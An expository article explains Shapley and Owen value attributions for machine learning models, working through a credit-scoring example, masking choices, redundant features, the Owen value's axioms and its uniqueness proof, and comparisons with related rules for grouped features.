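# Owen Values for Explaining and Debugging AI Decisions

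## How a model's output is divided among its inputs

In machine learning, attribution means assigning each of a model's inputs a number for its share of a particular output. If a bank's model scores a loan application, for example, an attribution divides that score among income, postcode and the other entries on the form. The Owen value is one rule for dividing the output, suited to inputs that come in groups, such as the pixels of an object or the words of a phrase. It extends the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the participants.

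People want such numbers partly for legal reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send applicants notices explaining adverse decisions, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite these notices as one source of the demand for explanations. They also note that machine learning models tend to rely on shortcuts, patterns that work on the training data but fail on new data. A developer who can see which inputs received the credit has some chance of spotting a shortcut.

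A linear model's output is easy to divide among its inputs. The model computes $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, so input $i$ adds exactly $\beta_i x_i$. This term measures the input against zero, however, which is a poor baseline for an input such as an applicant's age. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no such term for each input. If a model awards points only when income and location are both favourable, neither input earns the points alone, so dividing them requires a rule.

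### Turning a prediction into a game

Cooperative game theory addresses the same problem, with people in place of inputs. A game has a set $N$ of $n$ players. Any subset $S$ of the players is a coalition, and each coalition has a number $v(S)$, called its worth. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. When player $i$ joins coalition $S$, the worth changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the player's marginal contribution to $S$. A division rule takes the worths of all coalitions and returns one number per player.

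To apply such a rule to a model, let the players be the model's inputs and let $v(S)$ be its output for a given case when only the inputs in $S$ are known. Then $v(N)$ is the ordinary prediction and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output when nothing is known about the applicant.

A credit model built for three inputs has no output for only two of them, so somebody has to choose what replaces the third. This procedure, called masking, defines the game to which any division rule is then applied.

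### Three ways to mask an input

Here $x_S$ denotes the values of the known inputs and $\bar S$ the absent inputs. The simplest mask replaces the absent inputs with values from a fixed baseline $b$, such as all zeros or the average case, which gives $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. The marginal, or interventional, approach draws the absent inputs from the data without regard to the known ones and averages the outputs, so $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The conditional, or observational, approach averages only over cases that match the known values, so $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

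Different ways of filling in unknown inputs can give very different outputs for the same case. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that ignores the second one: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two inputs always agree, and (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common. Take the case (1,1) and suppose that only $x_2 = 1$ is known. With a baseline of (0,0), the first input is set to 0, so the output is 0. With independent draws, the first input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average output is 1/2. With conditional draws, the first input comes only from cases with $x_2 = 1$, which all have $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 1.

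| Masking | Nothing known | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent draws | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conditional draws | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So one model and one case yield three different games. Each mask also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues show that with an all-zeros baseline, an attribution can depend on how the data are coded. In their example, a model takes height, weight and gender, and a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if an equivalent model codes men as 1. Independent draws avoid the arbitrary zero, but they give the model combinations that never occur, such as (0,1) in the example above.

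Conditional draws require an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another, and taking that estimate directly from matching rows in the training data can fail badly. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes an applicant whose every value is unique in the training data, which easily happens with continuous measurements. Conditioning on any one input then leaves that applicant as the only match, so whichever input comes first receives all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every input equal credit, regardless of how the model uses them.

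Independent and conditional draws agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. Researchers still dispute which to use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) favours independent draws for someone who wants to change a prediction and conditional draws for someone studying the process behind the data.

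### The Shapley value of a credit decision

Suppose a lender's model adds 12 points to an application when the applicant's income (I) is high enough and at least one of two location features is favourable: the postcode (P) or the average income of the neighbourhood (R). The lender looks R up from P, so for real applicants the two are always favourable together or unfavourable together. The applicant in question has all three in her favour. Masking with a baseline applicant who has none of them gives these worths, in points above the baseline score:

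| Known inputs | Worth |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0 |
| P | 0 |
| R | 0 |
| I and P | 12 |
| I and R | 12 |
| P and R | 0 |
| I, P and R | 12 |

Income alone adds no points, and neither does location information alone, whether P, R or both. Income together with either P or R adds the full 12 points, and knowing both P and R adds no more.

Shapley's rule adds the players one at a time, credits each with its marginal contribution when it joins, and averages each player's credits over every possible order, of which there are six for three players.

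| Order of arrival | I | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, P, R | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| I, R, P | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| P, I, R | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| P, R, I | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| R, I, P | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| R, P, I | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Income collects the 12 points in four orders out of six, namely whenever some location feature has arrived before it. The postcode collects them only if it comes straight after income, ahead of R. In symbols, with $\pi$ running over the $n!$ orders and $B_i(\pi)$ standing for the players who arrive before $i$ in order $\pi$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

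$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(B_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i(\pi)) \right].$$

Many orders put the same players ahead of $i$, so one can collect them and sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The postcode makes a nonzero contribution, 12, only when $S = \{I\}$. The weight is then $1! \cdot 1!/3! = 1/6$, so the postcode's share is $12/6 = 2$, as before.

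Averaging over orders is one of many ways to share the 12 points. The usual reason for choosing it is that no other method satisfies all four of a set of conditions, or axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything there is to divide, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Game theorists usually set $v(\varnothing) = 0$, and subtracting a constant from every worth achieves this without altering any marginal contribution.
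- Symmetry: two players who always contribute the same amount receive the same amount. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Null player: a player who never contributes anything receives nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Additivity: if two games with the same players are added together, so are the shares, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

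Shapley needed only three axioms in *A value for n-person games*. The first, as Sobolev states it in the encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, is that if all the worth comes from the members of some coalition $T$, those members share exactly $v(T)$. This axiom covers both efficiency and null players.

In the credit game, the axioms alone determine the answer. In a simpler game, 12 points appear only if I and P are both present. R is a null player and gets nothing, while I and P are symmetric and must share all 12 points by efficiency, so each gets 6. A matching game for I and R gives each of them 6. The sum of these two games has the right worth for every coalition except the full one, where it is 24 instead of 12. A third game, worth −12 when all three players are present and 0 otherwise, corrects this and gives each player −4 by symmetry. Additivity then yields $6 + 6 - 4 = 8$ for income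 and $6 - 4 = 2$ for each location feature, without averaging over orders. Every game can be broken down into games of this kind, so only one rule satisfies the axioms.

The theorem determines how to divide the worth of a given game, but not which game to use. For the two-input model of Janzing and colleagues, the Shapley formula credits the inputs with 1 and 0 under the baseline, 1/2 and 0 under independent draws, and 1/4 each under conditional draws. Under conditional draws, half the credit therefore goes to $x_2$, which the model ignores. The null player axiom still holds, because $x_2$ changes the worth of coalitions in the conditional game even though it has no effect on $f$.

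Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten inputs had no role in the model's predictions, but conditional masking credited them anyway. They conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless for models because the same model can be turned into many different games. That seems too strong, since the theorem still gives a unique division of credit once someone has chosen and reported a mask. But a Shapley value cited without its mask is not fully defined.

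### SHAP

Researchers had applied the Shapley value to models well before the approach became popular. One early method, Shapley regression values, retrained the model on every subset of inputs and used the model trained on $S$ alone to represent the case where only $S$ is known. Shapley sampling values avoided retraining by filling in the unknown inputs with samples from the training data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the approach standard with a framework called SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

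Their first observation was that six existing methods, including both of these, produce explanations of one form. Each method approximates the model near the case at hand by

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The methods differ in how they arrive at the $\phi_i$. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. The numbers should add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy), and an input missing from the original case should get zero (missingness). The remaining property, consistency, concerns a change of model: if an input's marginal contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its attribution should not fall. Within this class of explanations only the Shapley values have all three properties. Consistency goes back to Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, who showed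 that a monotonicity condition could replace both additivity and the null player axiom.

SHAP also included a way to compute Shapley values with less computation. LIME, one of the six methods, already fitted a linear model to masked versions of the case, using weights its designers picked by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. A coalition of $s$ inputs out of $n$ gets weight $(n-1)/\left[\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)\right]$. With three inputs, the six coalitions of one or two members each get weight 1/3. A least-squares fit to those six rows of the credit table, with the coefficients constrained to total 12, again gives 8, 2 and 2.

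Lundberg and Lee defined worth by drawing the masked inputs conditionally on the unmasked ones. Conditional draws are hard to compute, so they approximated them with draws independent of the unmasked inputs, which Janzing and colleagues consider the better definition. For a linear model, independent draws give $\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - E[x_i])$, the coefficient times the input's difference from its average, which at least avoids the arbitrary comparison with zero.

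### Two inputs with the same information

A competitor of this lender might use the same rule without R, giving 12 points for high income and a favourable postcode. Since R follows from P, every applicant gets the same score from both lenders. The competitor's game has two players, and each adds the 12 points in one of the two possible orders, so the Shapley values are 6 for income and 6 for the postcode. At the first lender, income gets 8 and the two location features get 4 between them, so including the redundant feature moves 2 points from location to income.

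Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive this shift in general for a model with a duplicated input. They note that it is not obvious whether two related features should count as separate players. They also point out that in a fairness audit, if one feature is sensitive and another tracks it perfectly, two auditors of effectively the same model will report different numbers, depending on whether they count the second feature. An auditor measuring how much location matters to the two lenders would get 4 for one and 6 for the other.

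It is hard to see why income should get more credit because the lender recorded location twice. A split of 8, 2 and 2 makes sense in what game theorists call a glove market, where one trader owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a pair sells for 12. The owner of the left glove does well because the owners of the right gloves can undercut each other, but columns in a spreadsheet do not compete for a buyer.

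R contributes nothing once income and postcode are known, but it keeps its 2 points because it does contribute when it is added before P. *MinShap* (2026) gives a statistical version with a causal chain, in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ acts directly on the outcome. $X_1$ contributes nothing once $X_3$ is known, but it contributes whenever it is added first, so it gets a positive share.

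None of the four axioms rules this out. Symmetry ensures that P and R get equal amounts, but it would do the same for two unrelated features with the same marginal contributions. The formula's only inputs are the eight worths, so an analyst who knows that P and R record the same fact cannot include that information. Features also commonly depend on one another outside lending. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) points out that neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly dependent, and that SHAP software now includes the Owen value for this reason. The Owen value takes a grouping of the features as an additional input, and divides credit between the groups before dividing it within them.

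## The Owen value: sharing between groups, then within them

In *Values of Games with a Priori Unions* (1977), Guillermo Owen modified the Shapley value for games in which some players are more likely than others to act together, for example because they are friends or belong to the same political party. Each player must belong to exactly one group. Game theorists call these groups a priori unions because they exist before anyone divides the proceeds. Guillermo Owen is not the statistician Art Owen, who applied Shapley values to sensitivity analysis, which here means dividing the variance of a model's output among its inputs.

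One way to define the Owen value changes a single detail of Shapley's procedure: the average covers only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one straight after another, with no outsider in between. Casajus and Kohl (2013), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, define it this way. Call these the admissible orders. In the credit example, if income forms one group and the two location features form another, four of the six orders are admissible:

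| Order of arrival | I | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, P, R | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| I, R, P | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| P, R, I | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| R, P, I | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The Shapley values were 8, 2 and 2. The Owen values differ only because they leave out two orders, P, I, R and R, I, P, in which income comes between the two location features. In both orders, income contributed 12 points and the location features contributed nothing, so leaving these orders out lowers income's average and raises the averages of the location features.

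Adding redundant columns therefore no longer shifts credit to income, provided they share a group. Suppose the lender adds a third location column, the county (C), which is favourable whenever the postcode is, and awards the 12 points for high income plus any one of the three. Income now earns the points in the three quarters of orders where it doesn't arrive first, so its Shapley value rises to 9 and each location column gets 1. With $k$ location columns, income gets $12k/(k+1)$, which approaches 12 as $k$ grows. The Owen value gives income 6 whatever $k$ is, and the location columns share the other 6. It also removes the disagreement between the two lenders, since location gets 6 points at both.

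Both 8 and 6 are calculated correctly, but they assume different groups. *The union value* (Wiese, 2010) covers a glove market in which the two owners of the plentiful glove form a cartel. Each of them gets a quarter of the proceeds and the owner of the scarce glove gets half, which on 12 points is 3, 3 and 6. Without the cartel, the owner of the scarce glove gets 8. Which answer is right for glove owners depends on whether the cartel exists. *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983) used Owen's rule to study which groups players would choose to form. In the credit example, the analyst has to choose the groups. If P and R count as one fact, the model needs both income and location to award any points, so an equal split is natural. If they count as separate inputs, the answer is 8, 2 and 2.

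So it is misleading to treat the Owen value as an approximation of the Shapley value. In the credit example, an exact calculation with these groups gives 6, so more computing would not shrink the gap between 6 and 8. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes the Owen value as an approximation and refers to its results simply as Shapley values. Wanting a substitute is understandable, because computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels.

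### The same rule as a formula

Listing orders soon becomes impractical, so it helps to collect all the orders that put the same players ahead of $i$, as with the Shapley value. Let the groups be $G_1, \dots, G_m$, and let $M = \{1, \dots, m\}$ be the set of their labels. Player $i$ belongs to group $G_k$, which has $p$ members. Then

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v) = \sum_{H \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \; \sum_{T \subseteq G_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{h!\,(m-h-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{t!\,(p-t-1)!}{p!} \left[ v(Q_H \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup T) \right].$$

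Here $H$ is a set of $h$ other groups whose members all arrive before $i$, and $Q_H$ contains every player in those groups. $T$ is the set of $t$ members of $i$'s own group who arrive before $i$. When $i$ arrives, exactly the players in $Q_H \cup T$ are present, and the square bracket is $i$'s marginal contribution to them. Every other group is either fully present or fully absent, so only $i$'s own group can be partly present.

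The product of the two fractions is the share of admissible orders in which $i$ joins exactly those players. Wiese counts the admissible orders by multiplying the $m!$ ways to arrange the groups by the $|G_j|!$ ways to arrange the members of each group $G_j$. For example, seven players in groups of one, one, two and three have $4! \cdot 1! \cdot 1! \cdot 2! \cdot 3! = 288$ admissible orders out of 5,040. If the groups in $H$ come before $G_k$ and the rest after it, there are $h!\,(m-h-1)!$ ways to arrange the groups. Likewise, there are $t!\,(p-t-1)!$ ways to arrange the members of $G_k$ around $i$. The arrangements inside the other groups cancel because they appear both in the count of these orders and in the count of all admissible orders.

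For the postcode, $m = 2$ and $p = 2$. Its marginal contribution is 12 when income is present and R is absent, and 0 otherwise, so only the term with $h = 1$ and $t = 0$ is nonzero. That term has weight $\frac{1!\,0!}{2!} \cdot \frac{0!\,1!}{2!} = \frac14$, so the postcode's Owen value is $12/4 = 3$. Income is alone in its group, so the second fraction is 1. It contributes 12 when the location group is present, with weight 1/2, so its Owen value is 6.

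### Sharing between the groups

Shapley's weights appear twice in the formula, once for groups and once for members, so one can also read the rule as applying the Shapley value twice. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such rules for explainable AI, describes it this way.

The Owen value first divides the total among the groups. It uses the game between groups, also known as the quotient game, in which each group acts as one player and a set $H$ of groups has the worth $v(Q_H)$. In the credit example, the players are income and location. Each is worth 0 alone and together they are worth 12, so the Shapley value gives them 6 each.

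Casajus and Kohl prove that the members of a group receive, in total, the group's Shapley value in this game. In an admissible order the members arrive as a block, so their marginal contributions add up to the worth just after the block arrives minus the worth just before. This difference is the group's marginal contribution. Every order of the groups corresponds to the same number of admissible orders of the players, so the averages are equal too.

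A group's size makes no difference at this stage. Wiese illustrates this by comparing a German citizen's chance of becoming an EU commissioner with an Irish citizen's. Each country has one commissioner, so a citizen of the smaller country has a better chance.

Forming a group can raise or lower its members' credit, depending on the game. Wiese takes three interchangeable players, groups two of them and leaves the third alone. On the scale of the credit example, suppose any two of three features earn $a$ points, all three earn 12, and one alone earns nothing. The Shapley value gives each feature 4. The Owen value gives $(12 + a)/4$ to each feature in the pair and $(12 - a)/2$ to the one outside it. If any two features are enough for the full score ($a = 12$), the pair earns it without the third feature, and the split is 6, 6 and 0. If all three are required ($a = 0$), the split is 3, 3 and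 6. Grouping then lowers the pair's credit because two indispensable features count as one. The Owen and Shapley values are the same only when $a = 4$.

The Owen value ignores group size when it divides credit between groups, which is a drawback. If a model awards points only when two groups are both present, the Owen value splits those points equally between them, even if one group contains a single feature and the other fifty. This is sensible if the fifty features are copies of one fact, but much less so if they are separate conditions that an applicant has to meet. Some game theorists therefore prefer rules that weight groups by size.

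### Sharing within a group

A group then has to divide its share among its members, and the Owen value bases this on what each subset of them could have obtained from the other groups. Suppose that only the members in $T$ had turned up to represent group $G_k$, while all the other groups stayed complete. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, written at the card issuer Discover Financial Services, give $T$ the Shapley value it would receive in that modified game between groups:

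$$w(T) = \sum_{H \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \frac{h!\,(m-h-1)!}{m!} \left[ v(Q_H \cup T) - v(Q_H) \right].$$

If all the members take part, $w(G_k)$ is the group's actual share. The members split it according to the Shapley value of the game $w$. When player $i$ joins $T$, the $v(Q_H)$ terms cancel in the change in $w$. Averaging these changes with Shapley's weights for $p$ players gives the double sum again.

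In the location group, the postcode alone would get 6 points alongside income, as would R alone or the two together. Whichever is added first contributes 6 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 3.

A different partition shows the effect of outsiders better. Suppose an analyst groups the features by who supplied them. The applicant stated her income and postcode, and the lender looked up R, so the groups are {I, P} and {R}. Income and postcode produce 12 points without R, and R adds nothing to them, so {I, P} gets all 12. If income were the group's only member, it would get 6, because income and R together produce 12 and neither produces anything alone. If the postcode were the only member, it would get 0. Income therefore adds 6 if it joins the group first and 12 if it joins after the postcode, for an average of 9. The postcode adds 0 if it joins first and 6 if it joins after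 income, for an average of 3. The Owen values are 9 for income, 3 for the postcode and 0 for R. Income gets three times as much as the postcode because it can also produce the 12 points with R, whereas the postcode adds nothing without income.

Naudot and colleagues warn that scores under different partitions are not directly comparable. In this example, income gets 6 under one partition and 9 under the other, but the applicant and the model are the same, so the difference doesn't mean that the model relies on income more in the second case.

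Grouping can also settle part of the dispute over masking. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are statistically independent, independent draws and conditional draws produce the same game between groups, because knowing one whole group gives no information about another. In one of their examples, the model is $f(x) = x_2 x_3$, where $x_1$ is related to $x_2$, $x_3$ is independent of both, and all three average zero. In the extreme case where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, conditional draws produce the credit game again, with $x_3$ in the role of income. The Shapley value then gives $x_3$ two thirds of the output under conditional draws and one half under independent draws. The Owen value with groups $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ gives $x_3$ one half under both kinds of draw.

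The mask still affects the split within the group. Conditional draws divide the other half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, while independent draws assign all of it to $x_2$, the only one of the two that the model uses. In a lender's real data, income and postcode are not independent either, so even the group totals will probably depend somewhat on the mask.

### Partitions that change nothing

If every player forms a group of one, no order can break up a group, so all $n!$ orders are admissible and the Owen value equals the Shapley value. The same happens if all the players form a single group, since there are no outsiders to come between its members. In the formula, groups of one give $p = 1$ and $t = 0$, so the second fraction is 1 and the first is Shapley's weight with $m = n$. A single group gives $m = 1$ and $h = 0$, so the first fraction is 1 and the second is Shapley's weight with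 $p = n$.

Declaring all the features related has the same effect as declaring them all unrelated, because a group in this rule only keeps outsiders from arriving between its members, and this excludes no orderings when a group contains every feature or just one. Two inputs can only be grouped in these two ways, so with two inputs the partition makes no difference.

Three features also allow three partitions into a pair and a single feature. Two of these gave 6, 3, 3 and 9, 3, 0. The third, {I, R} and {P}, gives 9, 0, 3, because P and R swap places. The averages over the three partitions are 8, 2 and 2, which is the Shapley value again. This is an instance of a theorem by Casajus, which both sets of slides report. If someone draws a partition at random, and partitions that differ only in which player is which are equally probable, the Owen value averages out to the Shapley value. One can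 therefore think of the Shapley value as the answer for someone who has no idea which features belong together. An analyst who knows that the lender looked up R from P has a reason to group those two.

### Other rules for grouped players

Several other rules also take a game and a partition, and it is easy to confuse them with Owen's. Here are their results for the credit example, in the order I, P, R:

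| Rule | {I}, {P, R} | {I, P}, {R} | {I}, {P}, {R} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 8, 2, 2 | 8, 2, 2 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Owen | 6, 3, 3 | 9, 3, 0 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Group as one player | 6 for I, 6 for {P, R} | 12 for {I, P}, 0 for R | 8, 2, 2 |
| Aumann–Drèze | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Two-step Shapley | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 6, 0 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Banzhaf–Owen | 6, 3, 3 | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 3, 3 |

Treating each group as one player is the same as stopping after the first stage of the Owen value. Location gets 6 points, which are not divided among its columns. This is enough if nobody needs to know which location column mattered. Naudot and colleagues point out that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them are important individually, and the group's score alone does not show which. Adding up the members' ordinary Shapley values is a different procedure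 and gives location only $2 + 2 = 4$ points.

The Aumann–Drèze value comes from *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), published three years before Owen's paper. It gives each player its Shapley value in a game played by its own group alone. Casajus and Kohl trace the difference between the two rules to two views of what a group is. In Owen's rule, all the players cooperate, and the groups are blocs that bargain over the joint proceeds. For Aumann and Drèze, each group is a separate productive unit that divides only what it can produce alone. Neither income nor location produces anything alone, so every player gets 0 and the 12 points are left unassigned. Treating groups as separate units makes sense for firms that operate separately, but a model computes its prediction from all the inputs at once, so this rule can leave an entire score unexplained.

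Yoshio Kamijo's two-step Shapley value combines the two ideas. As Miroshnikov and colleagues state it, a member of group $G_k$ receives

$$\phi_i(G_k, v) + \frac{1}{p}\left[ \phi_k(M, v^M) - v(G_k) \right],$$

where $\phi_i(G_k, v)$ is the member's Shapley value when its group plays alone and $\phi_k(M, v^M)$ is the group's Shapley value in the game between groups. So the members first divide what the group could produce alone, and then split equally whatever it gains or loses by dealing with the others. Group totals match Owen's. The rules differ on {I, P} and {R}, where the two-step rule gives income and postcode 6 each, because its division inside the group ignores income's alternative of working with R.

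The equal split has a worse consequence for attribution, which is that it can credit a column the model never uses. In the example of the competitor who records only income and postcode, suppose the postcode is grouped with such a column. The group's share is 6 points and the group produces nothing alone, so the two-step rule gives the unused column 3 points. Under fixed-baseline masking, the unused column never changes the worth of any coalition, so the Owen value gives it nothing and gives the postcode all 6 points.

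The Banzhaf–Owen value keeps Owen's double sum but replaces the weights with $1/2^{m-1}$ between groups and $1/2^{p-1}$ within them. Every set of other groups then counts equally, whatever its size, and so does every set of other members of the player's own group. With two groups of at most two members, the weights are the same as Owen's, so the rules agree in two columns of the table. With three separate features the rules differ, and the Banzhaf–Owen values are 9, 3 and 3, which add up to 15. If the lender uses all three location columns, P, R and C, in one group, the Owen value gives income 6 and each location column 2. The Banzhaf–Owen value gives income 6 and each location column 1.5, for a total of 10.5. Read as shares of the applicant's 12 points, the Banzhaf–Owen values total 3 points too many in the first case and 1.5 too few in the second.

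## The axioms and what they prove

The rules for grouped players compared above all follow plausible procedures but give different divisions, so a plausible procedure is little reason to prefer one of them. Owen defended his rule the way Shapley had defended his, by listing properties that a division ought to have and proving that only one rule has them all. Owen used five axioms, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) restates in current notation. None of the five is redundant, because for each axiom there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other four.

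- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The Aumann–Drèze value breaks this axiom, because it can leave all 12 points unassigned.
- Null player: a player who never changes the worth of any coalition gets nothing. Kamijo's two-step Shapley value breaks this one, because it can credit a column the model never uses.
- Additivity: if two games have the same players and the same groups, each player's share in the sum of the games is the sum of its shares. Consider a rule that splits the total equally among the groups that matter, then equally among the members that matter. One scorecard awards 12 points for income alone, and another awards 12 for income and postcode together. The rule gives income 12 on one and 6 on the other, which makes 18. If the lender merges the scorecards into a single model worth 24 points, the same rule gives income only 12.
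- Symmetry within groups: two members of one group who contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same share. A lender would break this axiom by always adding the location columns in the order they have on the form, with P before R. Only two admissible orders remain, and the averages are 6, 6 and 0.
- Symmetry among groups: two groups that contribute the same amounts in the game between groups get the same total. The Shapley value breaks this axiom in the credit example. Income and location are each worth 0 alone and 12 together, but income gets 8 and location gets 4.

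Efficiency, null player and additivity are also Shapley axioms. Owen replaced the fourth Shapley axiom, symmetry, with one axiom for members of the same group and another for whole groups. He could not keep symmetry because it requires any two interchangeable players to have equal values. Three features that are all required are interchangeable, but their Owen values are 6, 3 and 3 when only two of them share a group.

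Additivity lets an analyst explain each tree in an ensemble separately and add the results, as long as the mask stays the same. The ensemble's output is a sum over its trees, so the worths add up too. The null player axiom excludes few rules on its own. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) lists the Banzhaf value and weighted forms of the Shapley value among the other rules that satisfy it. These are also weighted sums of a player's marginal contributions, so a player who contributes nothing gets nothing.

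### Why only one rule satisfies all five

The proof splits a game into pieces so simple that the axioms leave no choice about how to divide them, and then adds the pieces up. The pieces are unanimity games. For a nonempty set of players $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 to any coalition that contains all of $T$, and 0 to any other coalition. Every game with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a weighted sum of unanimity games, in exactly one way:

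$$v = \sum_{T} \lambda_T\, u_T, \qquad \lambda_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

Game theorists call the weight $\lambda_T$ the Harsanyi dividend of $T$, after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of $T$'s worth that the smaller coalitions inside $T$ do not already account for, so one can work the dividends out from the bottom up. The credit example splits into the same three games that gave its Shapley values. The pairs {I, P} and {I, R} each have a dividend of 12, and the full set has a dividend of $12 - 24 = -12$:

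$$v = 12\,u_{\{I,P\}} + 12\,u_{\{I,R\}} - 12\,u_{\{I,P,R\}}.$$

Now take a single piece $c\,u_T$, where $c$ is any number, positive or negative. The axioms determine every share in it.

1. Players outside $T$ never change the worth of a coalition, so they get 0 by the null player axiom.
2. Let $m_T$ be the number of groups with at least one member in $T$. In the game between groups, the worth is $c$ if all of these groups are present and 0 otherwise. They are therefore symmetric, and their totals must be equal.
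3. Every other group consists of null players and has a total of 0. By efficiency the totals add up to $c$, so each of the $m_T$ groups gets $c/m_T$.
4. Within a group $G_k$, the members of $T$ are symmetric and the remaining members get 0. Each member of $T$ therefore gets $c/(m_T\,|G_k \cap T|)$.

Additivity then gives the shares in the full game. A player $i$ in group $G_k$ gets

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\lambda_T}{m_T\,|G_k \cap T|}.$$

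With income in one group and the location features in the other, the credit example comes out as follows:

| Piece | I | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12\,u_{\{I,P\}}$ | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| $12\,u_{\{I,R\}}$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| $-12\,u_{\{I,P,R\}}$ | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Shapley's axioms divide the first two pieces the same way as Owen's. The Shapley shares of 8, 2, 2 differ from the Owen shares of 6, 3, 3 only because of the piece with all three features, where the Shapley value takes 4 points from each feature and the Owen value takes 6 from each group. The formula also reproduces the shares for the groups {I, P} and {R}. Income and postcode each lose 3 points in the last piece and R loses 6, so the totals are 9, 3 and 0.

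So far we have shown that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The average over admissible orders does satisfy them. In every order the marginal contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which gives efficiency. A null player contributes 0 in every order, and when two games are added, so are the contributions. Swapping two members of a group turns one admissible order into another, so symmetric members have the same average. Symmetry among groups holds because each group's total is its Shapley value in the game between groups.

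Step 2 is the only step that compares one group with another, and the proof fails without it. In their image-explanation paper, Zhou and colleagues state that four axioms uniquely determine the Owen value, citing Owen for the proof. Their axioms are efficiency, linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity) and two group axioms. None of them requires symmetry among groups, so a larger group could get a larger share.

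As printed, the two group axioms also exclude the Owen value. One requires any two members of a group to get equal shares if they are interchangeable when no feature from outside the group is present. If income and postcode form a group, they meet this condition because each is worth 0 alone, but the Owen value gives them 9 and 3. The other axiom requires every member of a group to get 0 if the group as a whole never adds anything. If a model adds 5 points for one feature and subtracts 5 for another in the same group, the group adds nothing, but the Owen values are 5 and −5. One rule that satisfies all four axioms gives each group its Shapley value in the game between groups and splits it equally among the members, whether or not the model uses them.

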